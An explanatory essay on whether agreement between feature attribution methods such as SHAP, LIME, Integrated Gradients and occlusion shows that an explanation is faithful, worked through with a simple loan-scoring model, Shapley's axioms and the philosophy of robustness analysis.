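# Agreement between explanation methods as evidence that an explanation is correct

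## Feature attributions, faithfulness and measures of agreement

A feature attribution is a list of scores that express how much each input, or feature, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. In a model that decides on loans, the features might be an applicant's income and debts; in an image classifier, they are pixels. People use attributions because they cannot work out these contributions by inspecting the model. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that tree ensembles and neural networks, the most widely used kinds of model, carry out too many operations for anyone to see a feature's role in the parameters.

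Many methods compute feature attribution scores, and two of them will often give different scores for the same prediction. There is usually no list of correct scores to check them against, so data scientists tend to run several methods on one prediction and feel somewhat reassured when the results match. People disagree about how much a match should reassure them.

### A small loan model

Take a lender that scores applicants with this formula:

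score = 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 2 × credit history + 1 × time in job

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, the other two features are in years, and the lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. One applicant earns 60, owes 20, and has four years of credit history and four years in the same job. The score is 30 − 20 + 8 + 4 = 22, so the lender refuses.

The four coefficients are a global attribution, meaning they describe the whole model. An extra year of credit history adds two points for every applicant, but this does not explain why this applicant scored 22. A local attribution explains a single prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own value, which gives +30 for income, −20 for debt, +8 for credit history and +4 for time in job. Credit history has the largest coefficient but ranks third by magnitude for this applicant. All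 the methods below are local.

Each product implicitly compares the applicant with someone else. A score of +30 for income means 30 points more than the same person would get with no income. The input used for comparison, which represents the absence of information, is called the baseline. Here it is a person with zeros for every feature. A refused applicant may care more about the comparison with an average applicant who, say, earns 70, owes 10, has eight years of credit history and five in the job, and scores 46. Multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's difference from the average gives −5, −10, −8 and −1, which add up to −24, the difference between the two scores. Income makes the largest positive contribution with the zero baseline but a negative one with the average baseline, although the model and the applicant are the same.

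Chen and colleagues give a starker example, a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zeros as the baseline. Being male gets a score of 0 if the programmer codes male as 0, but −10 if the programmer codes male as 1 and adjusts the model to match, even though the predictions are identical. Using the average person as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, but it compares everyone with somebody half male and half female. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including random draws from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and the loan example supports this even with a simple model.

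### How the methods get their scores

Now suppose the formula counts income only up to 50. The applicant's sixth ten thousand dollars, which used to add as much to the score as the fifth, now adds nothing, and the score falls to 25 − 20 + 8 + 4 = 17. This change alone is enough to make the common attribution methods disagree.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. At an income of 60, a slight change in income doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and so is income's score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the method began as a way to sharpen heatmaps drawn over images.

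Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients with this flattening in mind. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For income, each extra thousand dollars adds half a point over the first five-sixths of the line and nothing over the last sixth. The average gradient is therefore about 0.417, and multiplying it by 60 gives income a score of 25. The scores always add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, here 17 − 0.

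Occlusion, the most direct method, removes a feature and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded a classifier's probability for the correct label. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. In the loan example, a feature is removed by replacing it with its baseline value. Setting income to zero takes the score from 17 to −8, so income again gets an attribution of 25.

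LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many altered copies of the input, leaving out some words of a text or greying out some patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. If the copies of our applicant all earn between 55 and 65, income gets a coefficient of zero. If the neighbourhood is widened to include incomes below 50, the coefficient becomes positive. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that a fit that holds near one input need not hold elsewhere.

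*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that divide a prediction among the features. They do this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players.

On the bent formula, gradient times input gives income a contribution of zero, Integrated Gradients and occlusion give it 25 points, and LIME's result depends on a setting. The arithmetic is correct in each case. On the original straight formula, with zeros as the baseline, the first three methods all return +30, −20, +8 and +4. Ancona and colleagues proved that these three methods agree on every linear model.

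### Faithfulness and the missing answer key

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats it as the common requirement behind a range of formal tests. These tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Faithfulness is also a legal matter for lenders. A creditor in the United States that refuses an application must state the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored. The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues explain that the duty still stands. If an applicant is told that debt was the problem when the model relied on credit history, the applicant may pay off debt and be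 refused again.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also show why helpfulness is a poor test of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

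The appearance of an explanation can mislead experts as well. Ancona and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and occlusion to a network that had classified a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A viewer could easily prefer Integrated Gradients, since a hole in the middle is a good clue to a zero. The researchers then deleted pixels one at a time, following each method's ranking. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect, so the test supports the viewer's preference only from that point on.

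A known correct explanation, or ground truth, would settle such cases because a method's output could be checked against it. The straight loan formula has one once the baseline is fixed, because anyone can read the formula. Most models do not, for reasons more fundamental than a shortage of labelled data.

Expert knowledge is the wrong standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the outcome in the world from those that influence the model. Suppose a lender's model has picked up an accidental link between postcode and default. A banker would leave postcode out of the explanation, but a faithful explanation has to include it because the model uses it. Catching such faults is a major reason for wanting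 explanations. People also cannot label the model's own behaviour by hand because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

Researchers can test an attribution by changing a feature and measuring how the model's output changes. But removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it. If the output then drops, the feature may have mattered, or the unusual input may have caused the drop. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or in the attribution method.

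Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data themselves. Hesse and colleagues made FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with separate parts such as beak, wings and tail. The training images include birds with parts missing, so the model has already seen wingless birds, and the drop in output when the wings are removed can serve as their true importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to silhouettes, time series and tables. For tables, though, they lower a feature by one step out of a hundred, whereas FunnyBirds removes a whole part. On the bent loan formula, lowering income by one step from 60 changes nothing, while removing it lowers the output by 25 points. Even in data built for the purpose, the true importance therefore depends on how importance is defined. The lender has no known true importances to check against, because its applicants are real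 and its model was trained on real records.

### Measuring agreement

The lender can run several methods and compare the results. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, observe that a single prediction can have many competing and contradictory explanations, so the methods will not always agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about how they handle such disagreement. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree.

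Hardly any of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues compared the raw scores from different explanation methods. All but one said that these scores are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted line and SHAP returns shares of the model's output. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial, and called that "a clear disagreement". Krishna and colleagues based formal measures on these criteria, and later researchers have widely adopted them alongside the standard rank correlations.

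Suppose two methods explain the same refusal with these scores for income, debt, credit history and time in job, in that order:

A = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

B = (0.4, 0.2, −0.35, 0.05)

Rankings usually order features by magnitude and ignore the sign. A's order is then income, debt, credit history and job, and B's is income, credit history, debt and job.

| Measure | What it compares | A and B |
|---|---|---|
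| Top-2 overlap | share of the two highest-ranked features that both lists contain | 0.5 |
| Top-3 overlap | the same for the three highest-ranked | 1 |
| Rank agreement (all four) | share of features in the same position | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement (all four) | share of features with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Spearman correlation | how closely the two sets of ranks follow each other, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
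| Kendall correlation | pairs of features in the same order minus pairs in reversed order, as a share of all pairs | 0.67 |

Spearman's coefficient uses the difference between each feature's ranks in the two lists. Only debt and credit history swap places, so the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and the formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient compares the order of each pair of features. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

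Someone could report the Spearman correlation of 0.8 as agreement, but a loan officer who has to name two principal reasons would get a different pair from each method. A points to income and debt, and B to income and credit history. The methods also disagree on whether debt helped or hurt this applicant, which a ranking by magnitude cannot show. If we rank the same scores from most positive to most negative instead, Spearman falls to 0.2 and Kendall to 0. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which two attributions have a Spearman correlation by magnitude of 1.00 but their raw scores have a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

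Methods can also agree by chance, particularly when there are few features. Two methods that ranked our four features at random would share half of their top two on average, an overlap of 0.5. Of the 24 possible orders of four features, four have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with A's order, so a random ranking would match or exceed the 0.8 one time in six. The same caution applies to published figures. In one of their experiments, on records of criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, where random rankings would overlap by 0.71 on average.

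There are modest reasons to value agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues call it a "sanity check" and note that when the methods agree, it matters less which one a practitioner picks. That is true, and useful to the lender, but the applicant wants to know whether the model's output depended on the stated reasons, and two methods could give the same reasons and both be wrong. There is no answer key to check the methods against, so the question is whether comparing them with each other can take its place.

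## The view that axioms make SHAP trustworthy

Some users of SHAP see no need to check it against other methods. They hold that the reason to trust a method is a proof that it meets certain reasonable requirements, called axioms, for every model and every input, just as people trust long division without checking it against other procedures. The case for SHAP rests on a theorem about sharing the winnings of a game, which Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 and Lundberg and Lee applied to machine learning.

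### Averaging over orders

Take a model with two features and the formula f = 2a + 3b + 4ab. The output is 0 at the baseline, where a = b = 0, and 9 at the input, where a = b = 1, so there are 9 points to divide between the features. Two points come from a alone and three from b alone. The other four appear only when both features are present, and the formula gives no reason to assign more of them to one feature than to the other.

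Shapley's rule adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and b then raises it from 2 to 9, so a gets 2 and b gets 7. If b comes first, b gets 3 and a gets 6. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 4 for a and 5 for b, which add up to 9.

To do this for any model, we need to know the output for every set of features. The value function, v(S), supplies it: it is the rule for what the output is taken to be when only the features in S are present. In the example v is 0 for no features, 2 for a alone, 3 for b alone and 9 for both. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

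φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders. The second bracket is what i adds to the set. With two features, both weights are 1/2, so a gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

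When features do not interact, their order makes no difference. In the bent loan formula, which counts income only up to 50, income adds 25 points whether it comes first or last. SHAP therefore gives it 25, as Integrated Gradients and occlusion do.

### What each axiom rules out

Averaging over orders seems fair, but so might other rules. Shapley's argument for this one begins with four axioms.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set of other features. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that adds nothing to any set. Linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, and that doubling a model's output doubles its scores. An average of ten models can therefore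 be explained by explaining each model and averaging the scores.

Four other ways to divide the 9 points each break exactly one of these axioms.

| Rule | Score for a | Score for b | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: remove one feature from the full input | 6 | 7 | efficiency |
| One fixed order, a first | 2 | 7 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 4.5 | 4.5 | dummy |
| Shares in proportion to each feature's effect alone | 3.6 | 5.4 | linearity |
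| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | none |

Occlusion counts the shared four points twice, so its scores add up to 13. The fixed order gives all four to b because b comes second. If the model were just 4ab, a and b would be interchangeable, yet the fixed order would give them 0 and 4. Equal shares would give three points to a third feature that the model never uses.

The proportional rule fails less obviously. It divides the 9 points in the ratio 2 to 3, which gives 3.6 and 5.4. If we split the model into 2a + 3b and 4ab and explain each part separately, the rule gives 2 and 3 for 2a + 3b. In 4ab neither feature has any effect alone, so the rule has to use equal shares between the features that matter, which gives 2 and 2. The totals are then 4 and 5, which differ from the 3.6 and 5.4 the rule gave for the whole model.

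*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that every weighted average of what a feature adds to different sets satisfies the linearity and dummy axioms, but in general neither efficiency nor symmetry. Requiring symmetry forces the weights to depend only on the size of the set, which still leaves many rules. One is the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight. If a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, the Banzhaf value gives each feature 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned and so violates efficiency. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3.

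### Why only one rule satisfies all four

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that meets all four axioms for every value function. Sarpong and Commey outline the argument, and the small model illustrates it.

The uniqueness proof starts with the simplest games, in which the output is 1 if every member of some group of features is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to every feature outside the group. The members of the group are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1. The axioms therefore determine every score in these games. In a group of five, for example, each member gets 1/5.

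Every value function that starts from zero can be written as a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way. The small model's formula is already such a sum, with weights of 2 on the game for a alone, 3 on the game for b alone, and 4 on the game for the pair. By linearity, feature a scores 2 + ½ × 4 = 4, and feature b scores 3 + ½ × 4 = 5. Any rule that gives different scores must break at least one axiom. The last step of the proof is to check that the averaging formula satisfies all four axioms.

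### Lundberg and Lee's version, and a correction

Lundberg and Lee started from explanation methods rather than game theory. They observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a starting value and one score for each feature that is present. They then named three properties that these scores should have.

Local accuracy means that the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output, which is efficiency under another name. Missingness requires a score of zero for a feature that is absent from the input, such as a word that does not occur in the text, whereas the dummy axiom concerns features that are present but have no effect. Lundberg and Lee needed missingness to apply the result from games, where every player is present, to models.

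The argument depends mostly on consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. The proportional rule fails this test. If 3b becomes 8b in the small model, feature a still adds 2 on its own and 6 after b, but the proportional rule lowers a's score from 3.6 to 2.8. Its Shapley value stays at 4.

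The game theorist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a property equivalent to consistency. Consistency replaces both linearity and the dummy axiom. If a feature adds the same amounts in two models, consistency applies in both directions, so the feature must have the same score in both. Deleting 3b from the small model leaves 2a + 4ab and doesn't change what a adds, so a must keep the same score. In 2a + 4ab, b adds the same amounts as in 4ab, where symmetry and efficiency give it 2, so its score is 2 here as well. The scores in 2a + 4ab must total 6, which leaves 4 for a.

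Lundberg and Lee said that symmetry was redundant because it followed from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) showed that this was wrong with a counterexample. A rule that removes features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the model's output satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but not symmetry. If a model outputs 3 with two features present, 1 with either of them alone and 0 with neither, the rule gives one feature 2 and the other 1, even though the two are interchangeable.

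Restoring the original symmetry axiom does not work either. If an absent feature is interchangeable with a present one, missingness gives the absent feature zero and symmetry then gives the present one zero too, so the scores cannot add up to the output. Van Batenburg therefore restricted symmetry to features that are present in the input. He restricted consistency in the same way, so that the comparison covers only what a feature adds to sets of present features. He also corrected the weights in the printed formula, which gave scores that added up to 1 instead of 2 in one of his examples. He proved that the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency.

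The correction doesn't change the Shapley value, and few people would object to symmetry, but it does change what a mismatch with SHAP shows. The Saabas method, an earlier way to explain decision trees, follows the input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that the Saabas method must violate consistency because its scores differ from SHAP's. After the correction, a difference shows only that a method whose scores add up violates consistency or symmetry.

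The Saabas method violates consistency because the order of the splits can change with the model. For example, with a baseline of zero for simplicity, if a tree for 4ab splits on a first, b comes second and gets all 4 points. If the model becomes 4ab + b and the new tree splits on b first, b gets 1 point. Its score has dropped by three points even though b now adds more to every set of features than before.

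### Exact and estimated scores

The theorem applies to exact Shapley values, which require the model's output for every set of features. Four features have 16 sets, 20 have about a million and 30 have over a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the usual limit for computing the values exactly at about 20 features.

For some models, exact SHAP values can be computed without listing the sets. In the straight loan formula, with the average applicant as baseline, each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the applicant's difference from the average on that feature. For tree ensembles, the number of steps in the TreeSHAP algorithm is roughly proportional to the number of trees, times the leaves in each, times the square of their depth. A thousand trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six need a few million steps, however many features there are. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists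 exact algorithms for several other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

People who use TreeSHAP on a tree model therefore get the full guarantee, apart from rounding. Rounding is occasionally a problem, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that one of the faster variants is numerically unstable. The same paper describes a common workaround for other models, in which people train a tree ensemble to imitate the model and run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The guarantee then covers the ensemble, and how far it extends to the original model depends on how good the imitation is.

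Neural networks in general have no such shortcut, so most software estimates their Shapley values. One way is to average over a random sample of orders. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. They also proved that averaging over a single order and its reverse gives the exact answer if features interact only in pairs. Each pair's shared points go to one feature in the first order and to the other in the reverse, so the average splits them equally, as with the four shared points in the small model.

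When more than two features interact, estimates from one order and its reverse can be badly wrong. For a model that outputs 1 only when a, b and c are all present, the order a, b, c gives all the credit to c and the reverse gives it all to a. The averages for a, b and c are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, although the three features are interchangeable. In a five-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich found that the estimates added up to the right total, but one feature with an exact score of 0.60 had an estimate of 1.48, which moved it from fourth place to second by magnitude.

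In general, if the same sampled orders are used for every feature, efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom hold exactly, because they hold for each order separately. Symmetry can fail, and a single sampled order is in effect van Batenburg's counterexample. In *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) used Shapley values to measure the worth of training data and found that two identical examples could get different estimates. They proposed a weaker guarantee. With a stated probability, players that contribute nothing get scores close to zero, interchangeable players get scores close to each other, and a player that contributes more does not score lower than one that contributes less by more than a stated margin.

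LIME can also be adapted to estimate Shapley values. Its designers used their judgement to choose how much weight each altered copy gets in the linear fit. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fit return the Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. In the small model, the fit must match the output exactly with no features and with both, so the scores must add up to 9. Within that constraint, the closest fit to 2 for a alone and 3 for b alone splits the four leftover points evenly, which again gives scores of 4 and 5. With many features, Kernel SHAP fits only a sample of the feature sets, so it too gives an estimate.

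*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) begins to close the gap between estimated and exact Shapley values for neural networks. Its algorithm groups the sets of features, computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the outputs within each group, and combines these into limits on each Shapley value. It then splits the groups further until the limits are close enough or meet. On tabular data it found exact values for networks with up to 25 features, while the standard program for exact values ran out of memory above 20. For a network with 60 features it located every score to within 10% of the output in 13 seconds, although it failed to find tight limits on three smaller datasets. Even limits that do not meet are certain to contain the exact value, which a single run of a sampling method cannot guarantee. For the large networks behind most image and language systems, the scores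 people see are still estimates.

### From a theorem to a reference standard

People who trust SHAP because of its axioms do so mainly because the theorem removes an arbitrary choice. Anyone who divides a prediction among features has to choose a rule. If a fair division must satisfy the four axioms, only one rule qualifies, and anyone who prefers another has to say which axiom to give up. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) calls this uniqueness a "strong motivation" to use SHAP. Sarpong and Commey add that an axiom holds for every model, whereas a good benchmark result may not carry over to another dataset.

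When SHAP and gradient times input disagree about income in the bent loan formula, someone who trusts the axioms does not need to count how many other methods agree with SHAP. The gradient times input scores add up to −8 when the output is 17, so they don't account for the prediction. On this view, a match between SHAP and another method adds nothing to the proof. Integrated Gradients also returns 4 and 5 for the small model, and Sarpong and Commey point out that it extends Shapley's idea to continuous quantities.

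Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share the intuitions behind the axioms by asking volunteers to divide credit in two simple stories. In one, three men earned a profit in dollars equal to the highest score among them. They scored 5, 4 and 0, so the profit was $5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because either of the first two men could have secured the first four dollars, but only the first could have secured the fifth. In the other story, a sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough but only 2 with both. The volunteers' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network. This supports the claim that the axioms describe a division people find fair, but it is evidence of plausibility. It cannot show that SHAP is faithful to a model nobody understands, because the volunteers already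 understood the models.

The axioms have greatly improved SHAP's standing. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) criticises the axioms but notes that most papers using Shapley values cite them. Researchers also use SHAP to grade other methods. A catalogue of evaluation techniques by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists five studies from 2019 to 2024 that scored attributions by their similarity to SHAP estimates, and gives SHAP's "solid theoretical grounding" as the reason.

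Boetius and colleagues use their exact Shapley values to check programs that estimate Shapley values. The exact values are the right standard for these programs because they are the quantity the programs are meant to estimate. They found, for instance, that one recent estimator was accurate on some datasets and poor on others, which earlier tests on tree models had not shown. Judging LIME or occlusion against exact Shapley values requires a further assumption, that those methods ought to have computed the Shapley value.

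The theorem takes the value function as given, so it does not supply that assumption. Lundberg and Lee state their result "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed way of representing absent features. In the small model, the numbers 0, 2, 3 and 9 come from both the model and the choice of zeros as the baseline. Shapley proved that, once those four numbers are fixed, 4 and 5 are the only scores that satisfy the axioms.

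## The view that agreement between methods is evidence

Many people who run several attribution methods reason informally, like someone who weighs a parcel on two uncalibrated scales. If both scales show two kilos, the parcel probably weighs two kilos. A faulty scale could show many different wrong weights, so two faulty scales are unlikely to show the same one.

### From Whewell to robustness analysis

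The word consilience comes from the Victorian scholar William Whewell. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History* (1847 edition), he used "Consilience of Inductions" for cases in which a hypothesis made to explain one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class. Newton's law that the sun's attraction weakens with the square of the distance accounted for the relation between the planets' distances from the sun and the lengths of their years. It also explained why their orbits are ellipses, although nobody had seen a connection between the two facts. Whewell thought no accident could produce such a match, and he knew of no hypothesis with this kind of support that later proved false.

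Another of Whewell's examples is closer to comparing attribution methods. The physicist Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result nearly matched his earlier calculation from the colours of thin plates. Most people now use "consilience" for this sort of agreement between separate calculations, but *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* points out that later uses differ considerably from what Whewell meant.

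Whewell also believed that consilience was enough to establish truth. He reasoned that it would be too great a coincidence for a false hypothesis to fit such different facts, which *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* (Coko, 2023) calls a no-coincidence argument. John Stuart Mill objected that someone could design an inscription with two meanings, so that a wrong reading would fit every letter. Coko adds that Whewell's two main examples, Newtonian gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true by today's standards. Whewell's certainty seems to have rested on a belief that God had given the human mind ideas that fit the world. Without that belief, agreement can make a conclusion more likely but cannot guarantee it.

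The biologist Richard Levins came to the same idea from a practical problem. Every mathematical model of a population simplifies, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Attribution methods also simplify, since LIME replaces the model with a linear approximation and occlusion ignores what happens when several features are missing at once.

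Levins's main example shows how much work it can take to make models independent. He wanted to show that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model had two separate kinds of environment, and his second had a continuous range. Both gave the expected result, but he had used both to find the best possible population, leaving out genetics. He therefore built a third model, which included one gene with two versions, and got the same result.

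He also described two models that agreed for a bad reason. A standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. This equation leads to the conclusion that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. A model of many predators and prey, with no K in it, leads to the same conclusion. Levins traced both results to one quirk: a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended r to do. Adding a term −px for deaths from outside predators can reverse the conclusion. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger. Two models had agreed, and he still called the theorem fragile.

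The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He wrote about using several means of measurement or detection to "triangulate" on a phenomenon, a practice he traced to Aristotle. He opened with a passage from Charles Peirce, who wanted philosophical arguments to resemble a cable, which can be strong even if each of its fibres is slender, more than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

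Philosophers now call this robustness analysis, and they disagree about how much it can establish. Weisberg's *Forty years of 'the strategy'* interprets the 1966 paper as a defence of using several simplified models. Plutynski's *Strategies of model building in population genetics* describes robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* calls "robustness" a slightly unfortunate word, because it suggests a solid result and Levins was not offering a method that guarantees truth.

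### What a second and third method add

Suppose each feature has a 30% chance of mattering to a prediction, and a method flags 80% of the features that matter and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 features, 300 matter, and the method flags 240 of them. It also flags 210 of the 700 that don't matter. So 240 of the 450 flagged features matter, or 53%.

A second method with the same error rates, run on the 450 flagged features, flags 192 of the 240 that matter and 63 of the 210 that do not. This raises the chance that a feature flagged by every method matters to 75%. A third method leaves about 154 and 19, which raises the chance to 89%. The chance rises because each added method keeps most of the correct flags and discards most of the false ones, even though no single method has become more accurate.

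The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a feature matters start at 3 to 7, and each flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Three flags multiply them by about 19. A method that fails to flag the feature multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

| Methods out of three that flag the feature | Chance that it matters |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 1% |

Agreement that a feature does not matter is also informative, since it lowers the chance that it does from 30% to 1%. The second row shows why it is misleading to run three methods and report only the two that agree. Two flags alone would give 75%, but including the third method, which did not flag the feature, gives 47%, lower than after a single flag.

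Weak methods can provide strong evidence when enough of them agree, as in Peirce's cable. Suppose each method flags a feature 60% of the time if it matters and 40% of the time if it does not. One flag raises the chance that the feature matters only from 30% to 39%, but ten raise it to 96%. But if a method flags a feature 80% of the time whether or not it matters, its flag leaves the odds unchanged, and so would flags from a hundred methods like it.

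All these figures assume that the methods err independently. When a feature does not matter, a false alarm from one method must not make another method more likely to flag it, and the same goes for misses when a feature does matter. The methods will still tend to flag the same features, because each flag depends on whether the feature matters. If the methods share some of their errors, the second and third flags add less evidence, and if they always make the same errors, those flags add none.

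People who rely on agreement have some reason to expect the methods' errors to be independent. LIME can go wrong because of the altered copies it happens to draw, gradient times input because the output is flat at one point, and occlusion because two features can stand in for each other. These faults have different causes, so they should not usually produce the same wrong answer. Even with perfect independence, 89% leaves one chance in nine that the feature does not matter, so on this view agreement raises confidence but does not prove the explanation correct.

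### Schuster and Boge's criteria

Nobody knows the equivalents of the 80% and the 30% for a real method on a real model, because measuring them would require an answer key. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking for two kinds of robustness, which can be done without one.

Explanatory robustness requires that different methods give the same explanation for the same prediction, and different explanations for different predictions. The second requirement guards against blind agreement. Researchers in biology and particle physics have found methods that agree even where they should differ, which makes those methods' agreement elsewhere suspect too.

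Explanation method robustness compares one method with itself. The method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently.

To state these conditions formally, let z and w be two cases, each an input and the model's output for it, and let A and B be two methods. Let d′ be the distance between two cases and d the distance between two explanations. T converts B's scores into a form that can be compared with A's. People have to choose the tolerances ε and δ to suit the application.

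| Condition | Formal statement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Method robustness 1 | if d′(z, w) < ε₁, then d(A(z), A(w)) < δ₁ | one method explains similar cases similarly |
| Method robustness 2 | if d′(z, w) > ε₂, then d(A(z), A(w)) > δ₂ | one method explains different cases differently |
| Explanatory robustness 1 | d(A(z), T(B(z))) < ε₃ | two methods agree on the same case |
| Explanatory robustness 2 | if d′(z, w) > ε₄, then d(A(z), T(B(w))) > δ₄ | two methods do not match across different cases |

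The conversion T is needed because raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Schuster and Boge mention a program that draws Shapley values as a heatmap so people can compare it with other heatmaps. The lender could simply convert the scores to ranks.

Versions of the conditions also apply to whole models. A method that meets them should give similar explanations for two similarly trained image networks, and presumably different ones for a network with a very different design.

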